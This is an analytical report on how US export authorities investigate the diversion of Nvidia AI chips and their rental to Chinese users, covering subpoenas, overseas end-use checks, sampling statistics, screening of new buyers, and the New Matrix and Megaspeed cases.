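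When a lead looks promising, BIS often begins by asking for records. If a company in the United States won't cooperate, BIS can issue a subpoena under *Part 762*, the record-keeping part of the EAR. This is an *administrative* subpoena, which BIS can issue without going to a judge. If the company still refuses, the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

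A subpoena is useful only if the records still exist. Part 762 requires companies to keep contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records about transactions subject to the EAR. This includes records of negotiations, so a seller may have to keep emails about a sale that never happened. It doesn't have to keep records of a preliminary inquiry that it turned down, unless a "reasonably prudent exporter" would have thought the proposed deal likely to lead to a violation. For example, if a buyer wants 200 servers sent to Hangzhou and asks for a delivery note that doesn't mention the city, the seller should refuse and keep the email.

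Companies must keep these records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export and any later transfer they know about. If a seller ships a server to Malaysia in March 2023 and learns that the operator handed it to another company in June 2025, the seller must keep its records until June 2030. A separate Census Bureau rule on shipping documents, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, counts only from the date of export, so under that rule alone the seller could discard them in March 2028.

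Once BIS asks for a record, even informally, the company can't destroy it without written permission, no matter how old it is. Agents therefore have a good reason to ask early, but asking also alerts the company to the investigation, and the company may warn its customer.

These duties work poorly for rentals. For years BIS took the view that providing computing power wasn't subject to the EAR, so an operator that rented out chips in 2025 could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to keep its customers' login records. It may have lawfully deleted those records, which are the best evidence of who used the chips. The remote access rule amended Part 762, so the duties may have been different for rentals since 19 November 2026.

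US sellers are the natural first stop. In BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency suggested what a seller should collect from its customers:

- the customer's business licence, if it is new;
- the address where it will install the chips;
- the headquarters of the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents;
- whether the customer will use the chips, resell them or rent them out; and
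- if it is a cloud provider, a statement that it isn't letting companies headquartered in China or elsewhere in Country Group D:5 or Macau train AI models on them.

An investigator can compare the seller's file with this list to find missing information. But if the buyer lied convincingly, the file can be complete and still be false.

BIS can also make people testify. They can't refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination, but an individual who claims the privilege against it gets legal protection against prosecutors' use of the answers. BIS should therefore speak to the Justice Department before compelling testimony from anyone prosecutors may want to charge.

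If the conduct looks wilful, the Justice Department can use ordinary criminal investigative tools. A grand jury can subpoena bank records, and a judge who finds probable cause can issue a warrant to search an office or an email account. The 2018 Act amended the federal wiretap law so that agents can seek wiretaps in export control cases. It also lets BIS set up undercover companies and run them on a commercial basis. Agents posing as a reseller could offer 200 servers without questioning buyers, and would probably identify interested buyers quite quickly.

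Prosecutors generally need a court's permission to share grand jury material for a civil case. If they drop the criminal case, BIS may therefore have to gather some of the same records with its own subpoenas.

### Getting records from abroad

None of this lets an agent search a company's files in Malaysia. Part 762 requires some companies abroad to keep records and give them to BIS on request, but its provisions on subpoenas and court enforcement cover only people in the United States. A Malaysian operator with no American office may decide to ignore the request.

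Investigators therefore look for copies of the evidence in the United States. The operator may have a US parent or subsidiary with access to its accounts. It may use an American email service, which a US court can order to produce messages it controls even if it stores them in another country. If the customer pays in dollars, the money will usually pass through a bank in New York, whose records can identify the payer. These approaches help little if the operator uses a Malaysian email service and the customer pays in ringgit.

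The Justice Department can also ask the foreign government for help, often under a mutual legal assistance treaty. These requests may take many months, and the treaties generally cover criminal cases, not civil penalties. The foreign government may also refuse if the conduct wouldn't be a crime under its own laws. In Malaysia, for example, a request about forged certificates has a better chance than one about renting a server to a company in Shanghai, because forgery is probably a crime there and the rental is unlikely to be. Getting evidence from the Chinese customer is even harder, because China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

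BIS can ask for customer records before it decides on a licence, so an operator that wants more US chips has a reason to cooperate. That reason is much weaker if the operator already has all the chips it needs for the next four years.

### Evidence of who is renting

Contracts and bills can point to a customer other than the company that signed. A Singapore company may sign the contract while an affiliate in Hangzhou pays the invoices, or the contract may list an engineer in Hangzhou as the person to call when a server fails. Neither fact proves that the Hangzhou company is the Singapore company's parent, or even that it uses the chips, but either is a good reason to ask for the Singapore company's ownership records.

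Account records show who can control the machines. The provider usually has an email address and telephone number for each administrator, and may also have the digital keys that customers use to log in. If ten supposedly unrelated customers use the same key, the same people are probably behind all of them. This link is important when each customer alone is below the 12 million TPP threshold, because together they may exceed it.

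Network logs can show connections from China, but they are easy to misread. A connection from China may come from a Malaysian customer's employee who is visiting Shanghai. The logs may also show no traffic with China even when the user is a Chinese company, because it can route its traffic through Singapore or send engineers to Malaysia with its training data on hard drives. Logs also tend to be deleted quickly because they take up space, so an investigator who arrives a year later may find only billing records.

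Power use is harder to fake than paperwork. Nvidia lists a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts for its eight-chip H200 server, so 500 of them could draw about 5.1 megawatts at full load. If the operator has billed customers for constant use of all 500 but its electricity meter has never shown more than 1 megawatt, many of the servers may be somewhere else or may be dummies like those prosecutors described in the Super Micro case. Without the bills, the meter reading would be much weaker evidence, because idle servers also use less power. A reading of 5 megawatts would suggest only that the servers were busy and would not identify who was using them.

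Changes made around 19 November 2026 deserve particular attention. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator that follows this advice will leave emails and work orders about the move, which can show who its Chinese customers were and whether it really separated the systems or only relabelled them.

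### What cloud providers can find out

A customer is easiest to identify before it gets access. In 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud providers check customers who want very large amounts of AI computing, much as banks have to check who their account holders are. Limiting the checks to the largest users would exempt most cloud customers and fit the remote access rule fairly well, since a customer needs hundreds of advanced chips to pass the rule's threshold.

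Bank-style checks work best on the person who opens the account, so a reseller can supply genuine documents for itself and say nothing about its customers. A data centre also has to repeat the checks for as long as a customer stays, because customers change owners and add chips, whereas a seller can more or less stop checking after delivery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the restriction of remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how computing power accumulates and is used over time.

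Providers can also learn something about customers' work without reading their data. Heim and several colleagues argued in 2024 that providers could often distinguish broad types of work using information they already collect, such as how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much traffic passes between them. If a customer says it runs a small customer service chatbot but keeps 700 H100s busy in one connected job for three months, it is probably training a large model, and the provider has good reason to ask questions.

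Classification can show the type of work but not who it is for, because a training run for a Shanghai company looks the same from outside as one for a Swedish company. A customer can also disguise the work, for example by breaking it up or adding useless computation, although this wastes expensive chip time. For most rentals, the threshold depends on the computing power provided to Chinese companies, not on the type of work. Classification is most useful for checking a claim to the exemption for recommender systems, or for finding customers that deserve a closer look.

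### Why a chip's location doesn't identify its user

Some proposals to prevent smuggling would have chips report their location. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a trusted server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the response arrives after 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres and the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen couldn't respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than 25 milliseconds.

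The chip must sign its answer with a secret key that nobody can copy, or another machine could answer for it. A quick, properly signed answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because a busy network or a deliberate delay can also slow the answer.

The chip's quick answer to the trusted server is no evidence of who the customer is. If a Shanghai company rents the chip, its engineers' commands travel to Kuala Lumpur separately, and the server doesn't time them. The chip answers just as quickly whether it is working for the Shanghai company, working for a Malaysian university or idle. A data centre could therefore prove the location of every chip it owns while renting all of them to one company in Shanghai.

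### Screening a new buyer

Suppose a server maker applies in December 2026 for a licence to sell 500 eight-chip H200 servers, at $300,000 each, to a Malaysian cloud company. The cloud company was founded in February 2025 and had revenue of $6 million that year. Its only site has 3 megawatts of power. It names three customers (a bank, a university and a software company), which together need 60 servers.

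BIS's 2025 guidance treats a customer's incorporation after October 2022 as something to look into. This would be a weak reason to refuse a licence, because many ordinary AI cloud companies are that young. The guidance doesn't include a revenue test, but comparing the customer's revenue with the price of the order is an easy way to find questions to ask. The order costs $150 million, or 25 years of the customer's revenue, so somebody else is paying, and the analyst should ask who. This doesn't show that anything is wrong, because new data centres often borrow heavily.

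Power is more informative. If cooling and other equipment add 30% to the servers' own consumption, each server needs 13.26 kilowatts:

3,000 ÷ 13.26 = 226 servers

The site therefore has no power for the other 274. The named customers account for 60 of the 226 it can run, which leaves 166.

| Servers | What is known | Possible explanations | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Power and named customers | Ordinary business | Confirmation from the customers |
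| 166 | Power but no named customer | Spare stock for future customers; a customer the company hasn't disclosed | Draft contracts, advance payments, sales emails |
| 274 | No power | A second site; later delivery; resale; smuggling | Power agreements, leases, delivery schedule |

The 166 servers have a combined TPP of about 21 million, well above the remote access threshold. BIS's 2025 guidance recommends additional scrutiny for data centres that can run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, and this company is far below that. But 95 H200 servers are enough to pass the remote access threshold, and they need slightly less than 1 megawatt, excluding cooling. An analyst who looked only at sites above 10 megawatts would miss many that could supply significant computing power to a Chinese company.

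Suppose the company replies with a signed agreement for another 4 megawatts from March 2027. That is enough for 301 more servers, so the shortage of power has an innocent explanation. The analyst should still ask why all 500 servers need to arrive in January. The company also discloses that a Singapore firm has paid it $45 million in advance for computing time. The firm is eight months old and won't name its customers.

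The analyst has a good lead on the 166 servers but no proof of a violation. The Singapore firm may be keeping its customers' identities secret from a competitor, or it may be fronting for a company in Shanghai. BIS can reasonably refuse the licence until somebody identifies the users. If the servers had already been in Malaysia, BIS would have had to identify the users itself before it could penalise anyone.

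## Inspecting data centres in other countries

BIS can't search a data centre in Malaysia, but it can ask to visit one. In an *end-use check*, a US official visits a company that has received or hopes to receive controlled goods, and tries to confirm that the company is genuine and is using the goods as it promised.

A *pre-license check* is a visit made before BIS decides on a licence. There are no servers yet, so the official looks at the building, the power supply and the staff. If something seems wrong, BIS can refuse the licence. A *post-shipment verification* is a visit made after the goods arrive, when the operator already has the machines and the official can look for particular ones.

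The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, of which only 54 came before a licence. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-licence check. Many applications come from well-known buyers that don't need a visit. For AI chips sold to countries such as Malaysia, BIS usually had no application to check until the rules changed in November 2026.

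### A check, step by step

Suppose an operator in Johor, in southern Malaysia, bought 1,000 eight-chip H200 servers in 2025. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how BIS would normally check the servers. The audit covered goods at risk of reaching Russia or Belarus in 2022 and 2023, so its findings on the quality of these checks may not all apply to chips today.

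To choose a site, an analyst searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky transactions. The auditors found that analysts searched over different periods. One looked at shipments 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years. They worked largely by hand, with spreadsheets, and a senior official compared the job to "finding a needle in a haystack". A $300 million server order should be relatively easy to find, provided that the sale appears in records BIS can see.

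*Getting consent.* The analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The official who will make the visit arranges a date through the US embassy. The host government may want to send someone along.

The analyst asks the exporter for the invoice, the airway bill, any licence and, if possible, photographs of the goods. For servers, the most useful document is a list of serial numbers, which the analyst may have to get from the manufacturer.

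*Matching the machines.* The official should choose serial numbers from that list and ask to see those servers. Walking along the racks and reading labels can reveal unexpected machines but not missing ones, because a missing server has no label to read. Labels can also be false, as prosecutors allege they were in the Super Micro case, so the official should ask for each chosen server to be switched on, display its own serial number and run a short calculation.

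Technicians are often more useful to interview than managers. If the manager says the site has 1,000 servers and a technician mentions the 800 he maintains, the official has learned of a possible discrepancy that a tour might not reveal. Staff can also explain who asks for repairs and whether any machines have left the building.

*Reporting the result.* The official recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the company is following the rules, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the official couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it. A supervisor makes the final decision.

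Of the 676 checks in the audit, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Supervisors often had little evidence when they approved a rating. The auditors examined 157 checks and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the BIS case system. Analysts later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they couldn't even find the trip report. Missing records would make the next visit to a data centre much less useful, because the new inspector couldn't compare the servers with those the last one saw.

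### How many inspectors there are

Export control officers carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that there were 12 of these officers in June 2025. That is about 135 checks per officer, or more than two a week, in countries that may be several hours' flight apart.

The numbers have since grown. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for funding for 65. Its whole enforcement unit had 299 positions, and he wanted 669. He didn't say how many of the 299 were special agents, a number BIS officials put at about 150 in the early 2020s. A BIS spokesman said in November that the agency had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026).

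The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) gave an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads per agent. An agency asking for money has a reason to stress how busy its agents are, but an agent with 26 cases probably can't spend many weeks on one data centre.

Visiting special agents carry out some of the other checks, and so do embassy staff whose main job is to promote American exports. In a review of firearms exports, the GAO warned that these staff had no guidance on keeping the two duties apart. Someone who has helped a server maker find customers in Malaysia may have a conflict of interest when inspecting one of those customers.

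These numbers are hard to compare with the number of sites, because there is no official public count of foreign data centres that hold covered chips. If there were 400 in the five countries that BIS considers at higher risk of diversion, visiting each one twice a year would take 800 checks, or 43% of the worldwide total for 2025. The same officers also have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else that BIS controls.

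The Inspector General found that BIS checks less than 1% of exported items each year. That figure makes data centres seem harder to inspect than they are, because most of the chips are in a few large sites, which BIS can visit first. A single visit can also cover many chips. If checking a server takes one minute, two officers can check all 1,000 servers in Johor in a little over eight hours each.

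### When a government delays or a company refuses

If the Johor operator refuses to let inspectors in, BIS rates the check unverified and should put the company on an internal Watch List, which flags its name on later licence applications. BIS can also add the company to the public Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose good faith it couldn't confirm through an end-use check.

Listing has limited legal effects. Exporters can't use licence exceptions to supply a listed company. If a sale needs no licence, the exporter must first get a signed statement in which the company promises, among other things, to cooperate with checks. New chips for Malaysia generally need a licence anyway, so listing matters more for spare parts and network equipment. Listing may also deter banks and suppliers. It is not an accusation of breaking the law, and a company can get off the list by letting BIS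 complete a check.

The Entity List is much harsher, and the EAR treat blocking a check as a ground for putting a company on it. A memo of October 2022 by Matthew Axelrod, then the head of BIS enforcement, set a timetable for cases in which the host government prevents a check. If the government still hasn't allowed the check 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS begins the process of adding it to the Entity List.

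This policy can punish a company for its government's decision. The operator may be willing to show its servers while a ministry delays the request. The argument for the policy is that BIS can't tell an innocent company from a guilty one without a visit, and that companies can put pressure on their own governments. It seems to have had some effect in China, where BIS completed checks on 25 companies and took them off the Unverified List in December 2022. That same month, BIS moved nine Russian companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List because Russia hadn't allowed any checks.

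BIS hasn't always acted on unverified checks. In the Inspector General's audit, none of the 29 unverified checks from 2022 led to an Unverified List entry, and only 8 of the 65 from 2023 did. BIS doesn't have to list every such company, but analysts admitted that they should have nominated parties in 19 more of these cases. One company hadn't answered BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The visiting officer recommended listing it, but BIS didn't. Supervisors blamed staff turnover. BIS also added some names to its internal Watch List more than a year late and never added 15 others.

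A lasting solution probably needs the host government's help. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that recent trade agreements require several countries to coordinate with the United States on export enforcement. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. A government might still object to foreign officials inspecting private companies on its territory, even if it does not want to protect smugglers.

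### How a check can miss diversion

Advance notice gives an operator time to prepare. If 200 of the Johor servers are in China, the operator might borrow 200 from another site for the week, so that a count would still come to 1,000. The serial numbers wouldn't match unless somebody had changed them, which is why the official needs the list. Asking for the site's electricity records from before the visit also helps, as does inspecting both sites on the same day. Unannounced visits would be better still, but a government that finds out about one afterwards may not agree to another.

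Officials who don't have time to check every server have to take a sample. Suppose they choose 50 of the 1,000 serial numbers at random, which is 5%. They miss the diversion only if every missing server is among the 950 that they didn't choose. With one missing server, the chance of this is 950 in 1,000, or 95%. With two, it is

(950 ÷ 1,000) × (949 ÷ 999) = 90.2%

because the second must also be among the unchosen servers. Each further missing server adds another fraction of the same kind.

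| Servers missing from 1,000 | Value at $300,000 each | Chance that a sample of 50 misses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.3 million | 95% |
| 10 | $3 million | 60% |
| 20 | $6 million | 35% |
| 50 | $15 million | 7% |
| 100 | $30 million | 0.4% |

A 5% sample is therefore likely to detect a large diversion but can easily miss a small one. To have a 95% chance of detecting at least one of ten missing servers, the officials would need to check 258 servers, about a quarter of the total.

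The percentage is also misleading by itself. If five of a site's 100 servers are missing, a 5% sample covers only five machines and has a 77% chance of detecting none of the missing ones. At a site with 1,000 servers and the same share missing, a 5% sample has only a 7% chance of detecting none. Small sites therefore need a much larger share checked, and at a site with 100 servers an official might as well check them all.

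These figures assume that the official chooses the sample at random and that nobody can fake the servers. If the operator chooses which hall to show, the chance of missing the diversion could be 100%. Emailing the serial numbers a week ahead to save time also makes the sample easier to defeat, so it is safer for the official to bring the list on the day.

One mismatch doesn't prove diversion. The manufacturer may have replaced a faulty server under warranty, or a clerk may have mistyped a digit. The official should ask for the repair papers and then check more machines.

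These checks don't help if all the servers are present and the problem is who is using them. An official who only counts the servers will correctly report that they are all there, but won't find this problem. A visit to Megaspeed in June 2025 didn't end the questions about that company.

An official can use the same visit to ask for customer contracts, bills and login records. But a company that agreed to show its hardware hasn't necessarily agreed to share these records, and its contracts or local privacy law may forbid it from doing so. If the chips arrived before November 2026 without a licence, there may be no licence condition requiring the company to help.

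### Inspection rights agreed in advance

BIS tried to deal with this in October 2024 by extending its *validated end-user* programme to data centres. An approved operator could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to give BIS much more information and access than an ordinary buyer does.

The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required data centres applying for authorization to list their current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it, and to describe their security and network. They also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, covering misuse of computing power as well as diversion of the chips. The host country's government had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use. Data centres in China and other Country Group D:5 countries couldn't apply.

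After approval, the operator had to report every six months. BIS could require each report to include an inventory of the chips, their arrival dates, a description of how the operator was using them and a list of customers. BIS could also forbid the operator from providing computing power above a set limit to companies or countries of concern.

The programme is far better for an inspector than an ordinary end-use check because the operator and its government have already agreed to visits. The inspector also arrives with a recent inventory to compare with the racks and a customer list to compare with the bills, so the programme covers rental as well as smuggling.

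An obvious weakness of the programme is that operators with something to hide won't apply. Operators also write the reports themselves, so the reports are only as reliable as the visits that check them. But BIS can revoke an authorisation, which would be a serious loss for an operator that depends on regular deliveries. It did this in September 2025 to authorisations in China under the older part of the programme.

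The current status of the data centre programme is less clear. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the AI Diffusion Rule's "universal" type of approved operator as open to companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries, with a single authorisation for data centres in many places. BIS formally rescinded that rule in November 2026. The 2024 programme came from an earlier rule, so the rescission doesn't by itself abolish it. But the November rule also amended part 748 of the EAR, which contains the programme, and the rule's summary doesn't mention validated end users. An operator should confirm with BIS that the authorisation is available before planning a data centre around it.

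BIS could get some of the same benefits through ordinary licences. Now that most sales to Malaysia need one, it can make regular visits and customer reports a condition of each approval. This would not help with chips that operators received earlier, unless those operators want more.

### Empty offices in Beijing

A visit before the sale is especially useful when BIS knows little about the buyer. In November 2026 reporters went to the registered address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old Chinese company that BIS had allowed to build Nvidia H200 chips into AI servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a New York Times article in Turkish translation, describes an empty shell in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, with wires hanging where the lights should be. The building's directory didn't list the company.

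Staff at the park's management office had no record of New Matrix either, according to Times of AI. Chinese corporate records link two of New Matrix's main owners to companies connected with Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the New York Times that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to the server maker Inspur.

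An empty registered office doesn't prove fraud, because companies often register at one address and work at another, and a new company may not have moved in yet. But BIS approved New Matrix to assemble servers, which takes a workshop, staff and a lot of electricity. If the company does this work elsewhere, it should be able to say where, though it didn't reply to the newspaper.

The ownership links are more worrying than the empty room, but they don't prove that Wise Road controls New Matrix. An investigator would need to know the size of the two owners' stakes and whether those owners act on anyone's instructions. 彭 (2026) notes in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, a report on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, that nobody faces charges and that there is no public evidence that New Matrix's chips went to anyone who shouldn't have them.

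BIS says it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubts that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia is doing enough to make sure buyers follow the licence terms. The Information reported that Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. If so, more inspectors alone wouldn't solve the problem, because officials would also have to be willing to wait for the inspectors' reports.

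The licence conditions don't make up for a missing site visit. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. This can confirm what is being shipped, but not who will receive it.

About two dozen Chinese companies have approval to buy or handle H200s. Most, including the search company Baidu, the carmaker BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business, are probably easier to find than New Matrix. There may still be time to check the others, because in early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing to let them in, according to a Reuters report that 彭 cites. A US embassy officer could visit both empty addresses in a day or two, although a formal check in China needs the cooperation of the Chinese commerce ministry.

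## A worked case: the Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware since 2024, mostly for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. The case raises questions about all three routes. Megaspeed used to be part of a Chinese company, it seems to rent computing power to customers in China, and US officials suspect that some of its chips went there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no prosecutor had charged it by 8 December 2026. However, prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that one defendant, Shuwei Shao, worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology.

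### From 7Road to Megaspeed

7Road is a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. In 2023 it split off its Singapore business, which became Megaspeed, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Thairath Online reports that the split came about five months after the first US chip controls and that the buyer was a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le.

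That timing proves little, though it looks suspicious. BIS didn't introduce the headquarters test until November 2023, so in early 2023 a Chinese company could generally buy the chips through a Singapore subsidiary without first selling the subsidiary. Still, the owners may have expected tighter rules.

Huang had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road. Megaspeed's corporate filings named her as managing director for only the first eight months, although she also called herself chief executive. By 2025, Megaspeed's owner on paper was a shell company belonging to James Tan, a Singaporean who lives in Shanghai and is also Megaspeed's director. When reporters went to the shell company's address, they found an accounting firm whose staff didn't know how to reach him.

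In October 2025 an Nvidia spokesman said the company's compliance team had found Megaspeed to be "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China". The claim about ownership matches the registers, but the claim about who operated Megaspeed is more doubtful. Megaspeed's human resources manager told The New York Times that most of the directors were based in China and that Tan was never in the office. Singapore's government has since described Huang as a former chairwoman and one of the company's key controllers, so the filings that dropped her after eight months may have understated her role.

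Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer in 2023. AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told two House committees on 2 December 2026 that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concerns. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, thinks there were "many red flags" and that Nvidia shouldn't have taken the risk.

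BIS's older list of red flags already included customers with little or no business background, though Nvidia can fairly say that a new cloud company usually has no revenue and that BIS published its detailed guidance on screening data centres only in May 2025. Once the orders reached hundreds of millions of dollars, somebody should have asked where the money came from, which reporters were unable to find out.

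### Speedmatrix and the shipments

Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia products, worth nearly $2 billion. Most came from Aivres, the California server company whose Chinese parent, Inspur, is on the Entity List.

One import record, dated 27 June 2024, lists $25.4 million of servers containing H800 chips, which Aivres sent by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market, but BIS blocked its export to China in October 2023. The shipment gives an investigator a reason to ask who the final customer was, though anyone still holding H800s after October 2023 had to sell them outside China.

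The route also helps investigators. Because the servers left from the United States, Aivres had to name the recipient in an export declaration, and prosecutors could use the smuggling statute if anyone involved knew the servers were meant for China.

Speedmatrix's address on the import record was a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur that had a construction company's sign. Speedmatrix also had an office in a shopping mall in Johor, where an administrator told a reporter that it was "not clear" what the company did. Neither place could have housed the servers, so BIS needs to know where they went.

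Estimates of Megaspeed's total purchases vary because they cover different things. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) gives the highest estimate.

| Total | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Restricted Nvidia products that Speedmatrix imported into Malaysia | June 2024 to June 2025 | The New York Times |
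| At least $4.6 billion (about 136,000 chips) | Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian customs data | 2023 to November 2025 | Thairath Online |
| At least $4.8 billion | Equipment containing Nvidia technology, from trade records | June 2024 to February 2026 | YAC News |

The second total works out to about $33,800 per chip, or $271,000 for an eight-chip server, which is a believable price. More than half the chips were from the Blackwell series.

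It also allows a rough check on Megaspeed's electricity supply. If all 136,000 chips were in eight-chip servers, there would be 17,000 servers. At 10.2 kilowatts each, the maximum for an H200 server, they would need:

17,000 × 10.2 = 173,400 kilowatts, or about 173 megawatts

This leaves out cooling, and Blackwell servers need more power than H200 servers, so the true figure would be higher. A cloud that needs 173 megawatts is not small, although Nvidia's spokesman said after a visit in October 2025 that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud". Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, also describes a gap between the capacity of Megaspeed's declared data centres and the hardware it imported.

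The gap could have several causes. Some servers may have been in boxes waiting for a building to open, or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Megaspeed may have sold some to another operator in the region, or sent some to China. Power contracts and electricity bills would narrow down the possible causes.

### The investigation until June 2025

In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said the investigation began in 2024, when Commerce's monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor and found Nvidia products still in boxes, according to three unnamed people who spoke to The New York Times. The joint statement doesn't mention this visit.

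Officials worry about boxed servers because a company can show them to an inspector and ship them out the following week. But new data centres often receive servers before their power and cooling are ready, and Speedmatrix's deliveries had begun only about three months earlier. The best response would have been to record the serial numbers and come back. The same people said US officials suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had gone to China.

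US authorities first asked Nvidia for records about Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026), which relies on Teter's interview. In May 2025 BIS made a much broader request, covering Nvidia's direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The indirect sales mattered because Speedmatrix had bought most of its servers from Aivres rather than Nvidia.

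Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the joint statement. That month BIS agents also carried out an on-site end-use check with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.

The statement doesn't say where the check took place. The Singaporean officers' involvement suggests it was at Megaspeed's office in Singapore. If so, the agents could ask about owners and customers and copy documents, but they couldn't count the servers, because the known data centres were in Malaysia and Indonesia. The interview may still be useful, especially if Huang gave false answers.

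### Did purchases continue after the "no sell" listing?

The date of the listing is uncertain. The joint statement gives June 2025, but Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026) gives October. Teter testified that he ordered the listing after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks.

June fits the trade records, in which Megaspeed had stopped receiving advanced Nvidia chips by late July 2025. October better fits Nvidia's public statements. Early that month, its spokesman told The New York Times that employees had visited Megaspeed that week and found no sign of diversion. He confirmed Megaspeed hadn't placed an order for months but didn't explain why. It would have been strange for Nvidia to defend a customer it had already cut off for refusing access. If Megaspeed refused access later in October,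 the two accounts are consistent. Or Nvidia may have informally stopped sales in June and made the formal entry in October. Nvidia's compliance records should settle this.

The purchase totals don't show whether Megaspeed kept buying hardware after November 2025. The total to that month is $4.6 billion and the total to February 2026 is $4.8 billion, but they come from different searches and count different things, so the $200 million difference may not reflect any purchases over the winter. February 2026 may also be just the last month in the data, since a New York Times count of Aivres' shipments to Southeast Asia ends in the same month.

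The jump from nearly $2 billion in June 2025 to $4.6 billion in November is harder to explain. Indonesian imports, which the first count left out, may account for much of it. If they don't, a lot of hardware arrived after June through companies or shipments that the first count missed. A list of shipments by date and importer would show which happened, but none of the published totals comes with one.

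A "no sell" list directly controls Nvidia's own sales, and a server maker with Nvidia chips in stock could have gone on supplying Megaspeed unless Nvidia told it to stop. Shipments after the listing therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that Nvidia ignored its own decision. Teter said Nvidia didn't tell the US government about the listing. The EAR don't generally require a seller to report a customer it has turned away, so BIS can miss one of the best leads a seller has.

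### Nvidia's contacts with the Commerce Department

Nvidia was a potential witness in the investigation because its records could help identify the chips and their first buyers. Its dealings with BIS have therefore caused a separate dispute.

Nvidia acknowledges that Teter contacted the Commerce Department and says he did so to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. Most of the rest of this account comes from unnamed officials. According to YAC News, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Some weeks later, investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. They were also ordered not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. In August 2025, Teter emailed the agents on the case to say that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them.

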